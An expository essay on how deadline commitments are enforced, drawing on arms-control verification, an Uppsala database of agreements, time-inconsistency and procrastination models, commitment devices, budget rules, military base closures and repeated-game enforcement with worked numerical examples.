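# Enforcing commitments that cannot be postponed: institutions and verification

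## What a commitment with a deadline is, and what enforcing it requires

A deadline commitment is a promise to do something by a set date, or as soon as a set event occurs, where acting late counts as breaking the promise. States make such promises when they agree to destroy a weapons stockpile within a fixed number of years, and companies make them when they agree to halt a project once it crosses a danger threshold. Such a commitment can lose most of its value during a delay, whereas most everyday promises are still worth keeping late. A buyer whose house is finished in March instead of January, for example, still gets a house. Enforcing a deadline commitment is hard partly because the reasons to break it may grow as the date approaches, and partly because the other parties must discover a breach, agree that it is one, and respond while a response can still help.

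Suppose a government promises its neighbour that it will close, by 1 January, a plant that makes explosive material for weapons. In return, the neighbour pulls its troops back from the border in the autumn. On 1 January the plant is still running, and the government asks for three more months. If the plant needs only until February to finish enough material for a first weapon, then in March the neighbour faces the danger it withdrew its troops to avoid. It also bargains from a weaker position than when it made the deal, because its troops have already left. Closing the plant in April would not reverse this, because the material would already exist and might have been moved, and the engineers would still know how to make more.

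That promise has a fixed date. The government could instead have promised to close the plant as soon as its store of material reached 50 kilograms. This promise has a trigger, an event or measured threshold that makes the promised action due. A trigger can follow the danger more closely than a date, which negotiators have to guess in advance. But it adds a dispute about whether the event has happened, because the plant's owner weighs the material and outsiders cannot tell when it reaches 50 kilograms. A fixed date avoids this dispute because anyone can tell when it has come. Negotiators can also combine the two forms, for instance by starting a ten-year clock on the day a treaty enters into force.

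### The treaties that supply the evidence

Arms control offers a long record of attempts to enforce promises between parties that distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their long-range nuclear weapons by agreement in the early 1970s, and the pace quickened as the Cold War ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished an entire class of nuclear weapons. It also opened both countries to on-site inspections that had previously been inconceivable, according to *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015). START I, signed in 1991, cut the two sides' long-range nuclear forces. It also let American officials inspect Russian missile bases for 15 years, until those rights lapsed in December 2009, as Koremenos (2016) describes in *Monitoring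 provisions*. New START, signed in 2010, replaced it with lower limits and a new set of inspections.

The other agreements have many parties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons but has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons, requires their owners to destroy them, and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the only environmental agreement among them, requires its parties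 to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals by fixed dates.

The INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol are deadline commitments in the strict sense, because they require parties to get rid of something by a date. The NPT and the test ban mostly forbid something for as long as they last. Checking compliance works in much the same way for both kinds of treaty, so both are useful evidence. But while a party can keep a ban by doing nothing, meeting a deadline takes work, money and people, so even a willing party can fail.

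### What has to be in place

Writers on arms control distinguish between monitoring, verification and enforcement, and conflating them causes much confusion. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, for instance with a satellite or a camera at a plant's gate. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. Enforcement means the consequences that make breaking the agreement worse for a party than keeping it. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute and a London research centre, makes much the same distinctions and warns that verification cannot replace credible enforcement.

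A treaty can have strong provisions for one and almost none for another. Koremenos (2012) points out that the NPT has no provisions for punishment, while the International Coffee Agreements, which began in the early 1960s, set theirs out in great detail. She argues that negotiators may leave such provisions out on purpose. Nuclear violations can still be punished from outside the treaty. The measures that UNIDIR and VERTIC list include the IAEA suspending technical assistance, demanding the return of materials and equipment, and reporting the matter to the UN Security Council.

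To enforce a commitment with a deadline, the parties need a checkable obligation, a baseline, monitoring, a judgement of compliance, a response to violations and the capacity to perform. These elements depend on one another, and the early ones are easy to neglect because negotiators settle them before any party has broken the commitment.

An obligation is checkable when an outsider could tell whether the party has met it. "Close the plant" is not checkable until the parties specify whether it means switching off the power, removing the machines or demolishing the building. The NPT's parties undertake to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", a phrase too vague for an inspector to determine whether the date has passed. A panel of government experts convened by the United Nations (2007) recommended that states define their commitments, where circumstances allow,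 so that effective verification is possible. A section of the U.S. Code, *Verification of compliance*, requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on how far the components of each arms control agreement can be verified. The content of a promise also matters, since a total ban is almost always easier to check than a numerical limit. A single forbidden item proves a violation of a ban, and UNIDIR and VERTIC report that this encouraged the INF negotiators to settle on zero missiles instead of a small permitted number.

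The baseline is the record of what existed at the start. Without an accurate baseline, a party can appear to meet its deadline without fulfilling its commitment. If a state owns 1,000 tonnes of a banned chemical but declares only 800, it can destroy the declared 800 on time and keep the other 200, and even inspectors who monitor the destruction perfectly will find nothing wrong.

Monitoring then has to be quick enough for the parties to respond. UNIDIR and VERTIC set the test as a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for action, and the United Nations panel likewise wanted detection early enough to deny violators what they stood to gain. Suppose the plant appears to close on 1 January, inspectors visit every six weeks, and the owner restarts production the day after a visit. The detection delay, the time between the start of the violation and its discovery,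 may then be six weeks. If the parties need four more weeks to agree that there has been a breach, and sanctions need two weeks to take effect, the total is 12 weeks. If the plant needs 13 weeks to make enough material for a weapon, the arrangement works with a week to spare. If its engineers cut that to ten weeks, or its lawyers prolong the dispute by a month, the arrangement fails even though inspections continue as agreed.

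Someone must also decide what the information means. International bodies may have a mandate to verify, but the United Nations panel held that the states that are parties have the final responsibility for judging compliance. A fixed date makes it easy to tell whether a party is late. It is harder to tell whether the party planned the delay or something like a flood caused it. UNIDIR and VERTIC expect a compliance process to distinguish deliberate breaches from unintentional ones and minor breaches from substantial ones.

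Judging that a party has breached a commitment changes little unless a response follows. The United Nations panel wrote that for verification to deter, the consequences of a breach need to be clear and assured. Parties can settle some of this beforehand. In *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks analysis of how states might verify limits on the use of AI chips, the parties would agree what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Such an agreement would save some of the weeks that the plant's neighbour lost to argument, provided the parties still honour it when a breach occurs.

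The last requirement is that the party that made the promise has the capacity to perform it. In 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which obliges every state to maintain laws and border controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United Nations panel found that some governments lacked the means to carry it out even when they were willing. Penalties do little for such governments, and the panel recommended advice, cooperation and help in building capacity. Lack of capacity is a bigger problem for a commitment with a deadline than for a ban, because a party that lacks trained crews in June will probably not have destroyed its stockpile by December, whatever the penalty.

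If any one of these links is missing, the others cannot make up for it. With perfect monitoring but no response, the neighbour can see that the plant is still running after 1 January, but nothing is done about it. Small weaknesses in the links also add up. If each of the six held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. That figure is an illustration, and it leaves out deterrence. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that a would-be violator can never be certain of escaping notice, so a verification system can deter without being fully reliable. But this uncertainty restrains only a party that minds getting caught, which depends on the response.

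### How many agreements have oversight

Many arms control agreements have very little of this machinery. The best available count draws on a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database as covering arms control agreements since 1817. The centre released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, and the second version holds 128 agreements. The count isn't limited to ratified treaties, since it includes purely political understandings such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

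In April 2026 the centre brought together about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students to work on the data for two days. One team's paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues), sorts all 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. The highest is verified compliance, where an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. The second is demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks. The third is consultation, where parties may raise concerns but have no binding way to resolve them. The lowest level, no oversight of any kind, is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements, or roughly 50.

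The 40% figure is a share of agreements, not of weapons, although a heading in the team's own post refers to weapons. Each agreement counts equally, whether it dates from 1817 or governs the world's nuclear material today. The total includes agreements that have ended, so the figure does not measure the share of agreements now in force that lack oversight. Wan and colleagues describe their four levels but give no rules for borderline cases, and the work is a short post from a two-day event.

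The top level is also looser than its definition. Wan and colleagues place the INF Treaty and START there, although the two governments inspected each other under those treaties without an independent body. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues from the same event, examines the 99 verification mechanisms in the database. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, the parties do the inspecting themselves. That share falls to 53% among the 38 mechanisms in agreements with more parties, and international bodies do the rest. "Verified" in these data therefore means that someone other than the inspected state can check, which is weaker than independent verification but still meaningful.

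Chennery and colleagues find the 99 mechanisms in 31 agreements, while *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives 33 agreements for the same number of mechanisms. On either count, about a quarter of the 128 agreements have a mechanism for outside checking. If the two sets of figures are compatible, roughly another third rely on self-reporting or consultation instead.

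The strength of the checking varies widely even within that quarter. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues gave 31 agreements from the database a score out of 100, based on features such as the number of mechanisms, how deep inspectors may go and whether inspections start automatically. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The team chose the weights itself, so the decimals mean little, but the gap between these three treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention would probably remain under other reasonable weights. The scores measure design on paper, and good design did not stop the INF Treaty from collapsing in 2019 or New START from expiring in February 2026 with no successor. States have also made few new agreements of this kind. *Trust but Quantify* counts 17 new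 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

The centre's data offer little support for the idea that negotiators leave oversight out because strict checks scare states away. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined states that sign an agreement but never ratify it, as happened when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. It found no statistically significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and the share of signatories that failed to ratify. If anything, a slightly larger share ratified agreements with more verification. However, the comparison covers only agreements that reached signature. States that object to inspection may have it removed during negotiations, and the data would then record the agreement simply as one without oversight.

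## Why a promise made in advance is not enough

A government that promises in June to close a weapons plant on 1 January may fully intend to do so, but by December it may have good reasons to keep the plant running. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: a plan that is best for the planner when announced is no longer best when the time comes to act. A promise made in good faith can therefore fail. The other side can often foresee this and may refuse the deal as a result.

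### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the problem its standard form. Its simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses stand, the government does better to pay for dams and levees than to let them flood. People who foresee this build on the plain, and army engineers then protect them. It doesn't help for the government to announce that it will never build dams, because everyone can work out what it will want to do once families live there.

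An example with invented numbers shows how the government's preference changes. Suppose living on the plain is worth 30 to the settlers, dams cost the government 50, and floods would cause 80 in damage without them. If nobody builds, the total for society is zero. With houses and dams it is 30 − 50 = −20, and with houses but no dams it is 30 − 80 = −50. In advance, the government prefers that nobody builds. Once the houses are up, it can only choose between −20 and −50, so it builds the dams. The settlers gain 30 because somebody else pays for the dams.

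Kydland and Prescott derive the general condition for two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₂ the government's policy in the second period, and S the welfare of society. A government that chooses its policy when the second period arrives will set π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

It counts the direct effect of the policy and the effect on what people do from then on. The best plan made in advance adds one more term to the left-hand side:

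(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The factor ∂x₁/∂π₂ measures how the expected later policy affects earlier behaviour, which in the example is whether people build. By the second period people have already acted, so the government drops the term. The policy it then chooses matches the one it planned in advance only when the term is zero.

The problem arises even when the policymaker is far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the entire future into account at every step, but has no reason to count the effect that people's expectations have already had. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem also arises in a society of identical households, where there is no clash of interests.

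A deadline commitment often has the same structure. By January the neighbouring country has already withdrawn its troops, so the government has what it wanted in return for its promise, and closing the plant would only hurt it. If the troops were to leave only after the closure, the government would have more reason to close the plant, but it would then depend on the neighbour's promise to withdraw them.

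### How a task slips one period at a time

People also break promises to themselves, where nobody else's expectations matter. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), trace this to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards.

A person has a task that takes 10 units of effort at the first opportunity and 20% more after each period of delay. She counts any future effort at 0.8 of its size. If asked one period ahead, she wants to do the task at the first opportunity, because 10 × 0.8 = 8 is less than 12 × 0.8 = 9.6. When that opportunity comes, the 10 counts in full while waiting one period still counts as 9.6, so she waits. In the next period she compares 12 now with 14.4 × 0.8 = 11.52 later, and waits again. Waiting one more period always seems to take 4% less effort, so if she always expects to act next time, she never does. After ten postponements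 the task takes about 62 units of effort.

She keeps postponing because the cost grows slowly. If it rose by more than 25% a period, waiting would look more costly than acting from the start, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Akerlof (1991) argues more generally in *Procrastination and Obedience* that small losses from a series of decisions can add up to a large one, and he gives examples from politics and bureaucracies as well as private life.

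How much this harms her depends on whether she foresees it. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who believe that they will behave well next time, from sophisticated people, who know that they won't. Suppose the same task must be done by period 10. If she is naive, she postpones it nine times, and the cost rises to 51.6. If she is sophisticated, she reasons backwards from the deadline. In period 9 she would put the task off until period 10. Waiting in period 8 would therefore mean a delay of two periods, at 1.44 × 0.8 = 1.15 times the current cost, so she would rather act at once. By the same reasoning, she would act in period 6, 4 or 2 if the task were still undone. She therefore postpones only once and does the task in period 2, at a cost of 12.

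In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, someone must give up one of four Saturdays to write a report, and so miss that day's film. The films improve each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and a person with present bias gives later costs half the weight of immediate ones. A person without present bias misses the first film. A sophisticated person with the bias misses the second, while a naive one puts off the report until the last Saturday and misses the best film. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the costs of acting are immediate, even a tiny bias can severely harm naive people, while sophisticated people lose little.

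Freeman proves that an extra chance to act can make a naive person finish even later and a sophisticated person finish earlier, even if the sophisticated person never uses it. Adding an eleventh period to the example raises the naive person's cost from 51.6 to about 62. It shifts the sophisticated person's chain of reasoning by one step, so she acts in period 1 at a cost of only 10. An extension is therefore most dangerous when given to a party that sincerely believes it will need only one.

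In this example, a small penalty for waiting in period 1, just over 0.5, would prevent the delay, because (12 + 0.5) × 0.8 = 10. If she thinks there is only an even chance she will have to pay, the penalty must exceed 1. But she would agree to it in advance only if she foresaw her own delay, since a naive person sees no need to bind herself. High stakes don't reliably protect her either. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue in *Choice and Procrastination* that a person may put off important goals more than unimportant ones, because she keeps planning an ambitious version of the task that she never completes.

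The model fits governments and companies only loosely, because they are not single people. Still, a minister who expects to leave office before the consequences of delay are felt has a similar reason to discount them. The minister may also foresee the delay and not mind it, in which case a small penalty will not prevent it.

### Ways to bind oneself

All the remedies change what the party will face when the time comes. The most direct one removes the option of breaking the promise. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, calls this a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". A time lock on a bank vault works this way, because a robber gains nothing by threatening a manager who cannot open it. A rule at Yale likewise stopped instructors from changing a grade once the university had recorded it. According to Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms*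 (2022), the mayor of Providence, Rhode Island, had speed bumps built, which later mayors would find harder to undo than a lower speed limit. For the same reason, demolishing a weapons plant is a stronger commitment than switching it off, although neither removes what the engineers know.

A party can instead keep the option but make it expensive to use. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But Schelling notes that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people, since the seller would have to reach all of them. Schelling was writing about how to win a negotiation, but a promise has the same weakness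 if the person entitled to collect the penalty would accept payment to waive it.

Reputation is the easiest stake to offer, since the party has to deposit nothing. It works only if outsiders know both what the party promised and what it did. Even then, a party can escape by reinterpreting its words. Schelling notes that a negotiator who wants to retreat looks for a reading of his commitment that is consistent with retreating, and that opponents may help him find one. Vague promises make this easy. A party may also decide that breaking its promise is worth the damage to its reputation, as AI companies have done in withdrawing published safety pledges.

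Another method is for a party to hand over something valuable, usually money or equipment, that it loses if it breaks its word. Economists call this a hostage. Williamson (1983) argues in *Credible Commitments* that credible commitments mostly appear together with irreversible, specialised investments, and that partners use them reciprocally to safeguard a relationship. If the government with the weapons plant would gain 60 by keeping it open, but has placed 100 with a foreign bank that will forfeit the money if the plant runs after 1 January, it would lose a net 40 by keeping the plant open. The forfeited money could also compensate the neighbour. But someone has to enforce the forfeit. A bank that fears losing the government as a client may hesitate, and a neighbour that can seize the money without proof may be tempted to invent a breach. A hostage therefore replaces the need to trust the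 party with the need to trust the holder, which is an improvement only if the holder has less to gain from cheating.

Delegation takes the decision away from the party that would be tempted. The main example is monetary policy, where Kydland and Prescott found the same problem as on the flood plain. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government is therefore tempted to raise inflation unexpectedly, people learn to expect it, and the country ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker is less tempted, so people expect less inflation and the country gets less. This works only if the government cannot dismiss the banker or overrule the decision. The United Kingdom's Climate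 Change Committee, which advises the government on its climate targets and reports on its progress, has weaker protection. According to Verfassungsblog, a government could cut its budget, leave its seats empty or abolish it by ordinary legislation. The committee's protection is the political damage that a government might suffer for doing so.

The most fundamental protection is a constitutional limit on the ruler. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the state's promise to repay its debts credible. In 1672 Charles II had stopped payments to his creditors, and they could do little about it. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation and could make the Crown honor its debts, and within a few years the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which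 North and Weingast took as evidence that lenders now trusted the state.

But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the interest Britain paid on its debt stayed high and unstable for roughly four decades after the revolution, and moved with wars and political upheaval. The new institutions may have let the government borrow more well before they let it borrow cheaply, or they may have mattered less than North and Weingast believed. Either way, lenders did not simply trust the constitutional change, and a state that must convince its neighbour by next January cannot wait 40 years to build a good record. Constitutional protection is also slow to obtain and has no force abroad. According to Verfassungsblog, it uses up scarce political capital and never fully rules out a later change.

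### When delay changes who is stronger

Most of these devices need someone outside the bargain, such as a court, an electorate or the holder of a bond. States may have no such third party. The difficulty is greatest when the party making the promise is growing stronger, because it can later demand better terms. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows how this can lead to a war that both sides would rather avoid, even when each knows everything about the other.

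Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide the income from a territory, worth 1 a year. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance from next year. The winner takes everything, but war permanently destroys 20% of the income. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will be able to expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year from a war and will accept no less, leaving the declining state at most 0.52 a year. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it will attack now, because even taking all the income in the first year would not make up for losing 0.04 in every later year.

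Both states would do better with a permanent split of 0.6 for the declining state and 0.4 for the rising one than by fighting now, which would give them an expected 0.56 and 0.24. The rising state would gladly promise to respect that split. But the declining state knows that next year the rising state could expect 0.48 from a war and would therefore demand more than 0.4.

When states value the future nearly as much as the present, Powell's condition for war in this model is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which exceeds 0.2. If the chance of winning rose by only 20 percentage points, the left side would be 0.16 and the declining state would prefer to wait. The speed of the rise also matters, because a 30-point rise spread evenly over three years gives only 0.1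 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year, which does not meet the condition in any year.

The owner of the weapons plant is a rising state in this sense. It asks for three more months and promises to close the plant afterwards, but it will have less reason to keep that promise in April than in January. The threat of retaliation can hold partners to their word when they expect to deal with each other again, but it weakens if one of them will soon be too strong to punish. Powell's condition suggests that keeping each shift small would help. The neighbour could withdraw its troops in stages, each following the removal of some of the plant's machines, so that neither side depends on one large promise. Staging helps less if the danger rises suddenly, as it does when the plant finishes enough material for a first weapon.

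### Deficit limits and base closures

Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind another as one source of commitment problems. Domestic politics is useful for testing the remedies because the rules are public, and observers can see who changed them and what they lost by doing so.

In 1985 the United States Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which set a falling limit on the federal deficit, from about $172 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit more than $10 billion over the limit, automatic cuts would follow, half from defence and half from other programmes. The cuts were meant to be so unpleasant that Congress would agree on a budget to avoid them.

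The Supreme Court struck down the mechanism's first version in 1986 because Congress could remove the official who ordered the cuts, so he lacked the independence the constitution required. In 1987 Congress gave the task to the president's budget office and moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. The test used forecasts instead of results, so an optimistic forecast could satisfy it. Congress also shifted some payments, including a military payday, from one fiscal year to another. In 1990 a weakening economy and the rescue of failed savings banks pushed the deficit to about $221 billion, against a revised limit of $100 billion. The automatic cuts for the coming year would have been enormous. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the deficit limits with caps on spending and a rule that Congress must offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. In 1993, when the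 budget was supposed to balance, the deficit was about $255 billion.

Congress could change the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit rule with an ordinary law and the president's signature, and the members who voted for the change suffered little politically. Bush suffered more, but mostly because the 1990 deal raised taxes after he had promised not to. The size of the automatic spending cuts was part of the problem. Schelling remarks that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe, and by 1990 few people in Washington believed that Congress would let the cuts happen. The law may still have restrained spending for a while, since the deficit fell from about $221 billion in 1986 to $150 billion in 1987, though other causes contributed.

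The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact had a penalty of a more believable size, but left the decision to governments that had reason not to impose it. The pact backed a ceiling on government deficits of 3% of national income, and countries that used the euro could be fined up to 0.5% of national income if they stayed above it. Germany had pushed hardest for the pact in the 1990s. By 2003 both Germany and France were over the ceiling for a second year, and in November the European Commission recommended the last formal step before penalties. The finance ministers had to decide. A country could not vote on its own case, but Germany and France could vote on each other's. The recommendation did not win the required majority, and the ministers suspended both procedures.

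The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice, which annulled the suspension in July 2004. But the court could not make the ministers vote for the next step, and neither country paid a fine. In 2005 the governments rewrote the pact to allow more exceptions. For breaking the rule, France and Germany had faced a legal defeat and some resentment among smaller states that had made painful cuts to comply. In 2011 the EU changed the voting rule so that many penalties take effect unless a large majority of governments votes to stop them. When Spain and Portugal later missed their targets, the Commission recommended a fine of zero for each, and in 2016 the ministers agreed. The stricter voting rule had little effect because the Commission, which proposed the penalties, did not want to impose them.

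The commissions that close American military bases did much better. Most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases, but each fought to keep the ones in their own district, and the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade after 1977. In 1988 Congress gave the choice to an independent commission, and a 1990 law set up the procedure for later rounds. The Secretary of Defense proposes a list, and the commission reviews and amends it. The president must accept or reject the list as a whole, and can send it back to the commission once. After he accepts it, Congress has 45 days to reject the entire list. If Congress does nothing, the Pentagon must begin the closures within two years and finish within six.

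The base-closure process was a deadline commitment, and it held. The four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed nearly 100 major bases, and the House of Representatives voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the 2005 list. Congress could have saved a single base at any time by passing a new law. But a member seeking such a law had to persuade majorities in both chambers to reopen a settled list, and a president who had already approved the list could veto the law. Members whose own bases were safe had good reason to refuse.

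The base-closure commissions probably worked because closures hurt only a minority of districts, and the members from those districts could not recruit enough allies to stop them. The automatic budget cuts under Gramm–Rudman–Hollings threatened the voters of almost every member, so it was easy to assemble a majority against the law, and Congress overturned it. Both the closures and the cuts happened by default, but a default helps only if the people who would lose from it are too few to change the rule.

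Even the base-closure procedure can hold members of Congress to a list only after they have agreed to create a commission. After the 1995 round, the Clinton administration moved to preserve jobs at two large Air Force depots on the list, in Texas and California, by letting private contractors take over the work on site. Many members saw this as cheating, and Congress did not authorise another round until December 2001, for 2005. That round cost about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $21 billion. Congress has since turned down repeated Pentagon requests for another.

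### When a binding promise is a mistake

The strictest promise is not always the best, because a party that binds itself gives up the chance to react to news. Schelling warned that someone who makes an irrevocable commitment may find that the other side cannot give way, or has made an incompatible commitment of its own, and then neither can retreat. Rogoff reached a similar conclusion about central banks. His ideal central banker dislikes inflation more than the public does but still cares about employment, because a banker who cared only about inflation would respond badly to a shock such as a sudden rise in oil prices.

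People seem to value this freedom. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson asks why so few people buy devices that would stop them procrastinating. In his main example, an hour-long task costs $20 on average, but the cost varies daily between nothing and $40. Each day of delay costs $5, and the person counts later costs at 0.7 of their size. Even if she foresees her procrastination perfectly, she prefers to leave the date open because a fixed date might fall on a day when the hour is expensive. Where a commitment would be worth having, a $5 setup charge is usually enough to put her off.

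The result depends on a loss that builds up slowly and falls on the person who delays. Arms control often has neither feature. If three months' delay gives a state its first bomb, the loss comes all at once and falls mainly on the neighbour, so how much flexibility the state wants is a poor guide to how much it should have. Laibson's reasoning applies better to commitments that are cheaper or safer to carry out on some days than on others, such as destroying chemical weapons.

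A rule can allow for changed facts without handing the decision back to the party tempted to break it. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a rule of "no flood relief, period" with one that sets in advance different responses to different circumstances. Both are binding because the policymaker doesn't choose the response at the time. Gramm–Rudman–Hollings included such an exception, letting Congress suspend the cuts in a recession. Verfassungsblog recommends that any arrangement designed to bind future generations include a release mechanism, and that its creators go through stricter deliberation than usual before adopting it.

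In December, engineers at the government's weapons plant might find that a shutdown on 1 January could release radioactive gas. If the promise had no exceptions, the government would have to either break it or risk an accident. But if any safety concern justified a delay, the government could use one as a pretext every January. The agreement could instead allow a delay only if engineers from a third country confirm the danger and the plant stops making new material in the meantime. That would give the government time to shut down safely without letting it use the delay to finish a weapon.

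## When the threat of retaliation keeps an agreement alive

No court can order a government to close a weapons plant, and two rival states may not find an outsider they both trust to hold a bond or confirm an excuse. They can still enforce a bargain themselves if each would lose more if cooperation ended than it could gain by cheating. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the political scientist Xinyuan Dai says has largely shaped work on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

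Suppose two states agree not to build a new missile. If both keep the agreement, each gains 3 a year in money saved and danger avoided. If one builds in secret while the other holds back, the builder gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both build, each gains 1. In any single year a state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each gets 1 instead of 3. But if they expect to deal with each other for many years, each can threaten to build as soon as it catches the other building. A cheater would then get 2 a year more than it would by keeping the agreement until the other state found out, and 2 a year less from then on.

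### How long cheating can go unpunished

Let c be the yearly payoff from cooperation, a the yearly payoff from undetected cheating, and b the yearly payoff after cooperation collapses, where a > c > b. Let D be the detection delay in years and r the discount rate, which measures how quickly future payoffs lose value. At r = 0.1, a payoff one year from now is worth about 10% less than the same payoff today. Each state cooperates until it discovers cheating and then never cooperates again, a strategy called a grim trigger.

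A cheater gains an extra a − c a year for D years. In today's terms that is worth (a − c)(1 − e^(−rD))/r. From then on it loses c − b a year, which is worth (c − b)e^(−rD)/r. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if the loss is no smaller than the gain. Multiplying both sides by r gives the condition

(c − b)e^(−rD) ≥ (a − c)(1 − e^(−rD)).

Solving for D gives the longest delay at which the threat still works:

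D = (1/r) ln[(a − b)/(a − c)].

With c = 3, b = 1, r = 0.1 and a = 5, the limit is about 6.9 years, so the agreement could survive quite poor monitoring. If undetected cheating is worth 20 a year instead of 5, the limit falls to 1.1 years. A harsher punishment would help only a little in this second case, raising the limit to 1.6 years even if the collapse of cooperation left the cheater with nothing. Impatience has a larger effect, since a discount rate of 0.2 would halve the limit in both cases.

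A threat of endless punishment is also hard to believe, because the state that carries it out loses 2 a year too and has reason to make peace. If the states later return to cooperation, the punishment must still last long enough to cancel the gain from cheating. If cheating takes a year to detect, about 13 months of punishment is enough when cheating is worth 5 a year, but more than 22 years is needed when it is worth 20. Few governments could credibly threaten to punish for that long.

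Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives an equivalent condition for what he calls the enforcement phase of an agreement. The delay in his condition covers both detection and response. For the weapons plant, D would therefore be the full 12 weeks of inspection, argument and sanctions, not just the six weeks between inspections.

Fearon also lets the two states receive different shares. State 1 gets z and state 2 gets 1 − z, while the lack of an agreement costs them c₁ and c₂ a year. The agreement holds if

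rD ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)] and rD ≤ ln[(a + c₂)/(a − (1 − z))].

The first part is the earlier formula with z in place of c and −c₁ in place of b. Because both parts must hold, the state with more reason to cheat sets the limit. If a = 2, both costs are 1 and r is 0.1, an equal split survives a delay of up to 6.9 years. If state 1 takes 80%, the limit for state 2 falls to 5.1 years. A one-sided deal is thus harder to enforce, unless the disadvantaged state would suffer badly without a deal.

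Retaliation works well when a state can see a violation quickly and answer it in kind. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites, which each superpower could leave alone on the understanding that the other would do the same. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, had the same advantage. Either side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing, and could then resume its own.

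### When punishment comes too late

The condition assumes that cheating brings a steady income, which stops once the other side responds. Breaking a deadline commitment may instead bring the whole reward at once. Suppose it is worth a lump sum G. The threat of lost cooperation then works only if

G ≤ (c − b)e^(−rD)/r.

With c = 3, b = 1 and r = 0.1, the right-hand side cannot exceed 20, even if the other state responds instantly. A government that gains 30 by finishing its first weapon would therefore accept the punishment. Better monitoring can change this only if it reveals the violation before the weapon is complete.

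A decisive violation also changes what happens after cooperation ends. Once the government has a weapon, it might be able to extract concessions from its neighbour and do better than it did under the agreement. If b rises from 1 to 3.5 while c stays at 3, the collapse of the agreement is no longer a punishment. Fearon makes this point about civil wars, where a faction that gains power may use it to eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents. Those opponents cannot retaliate afterwards, so the prospect of retaliation does not protect a power-sharing deal.

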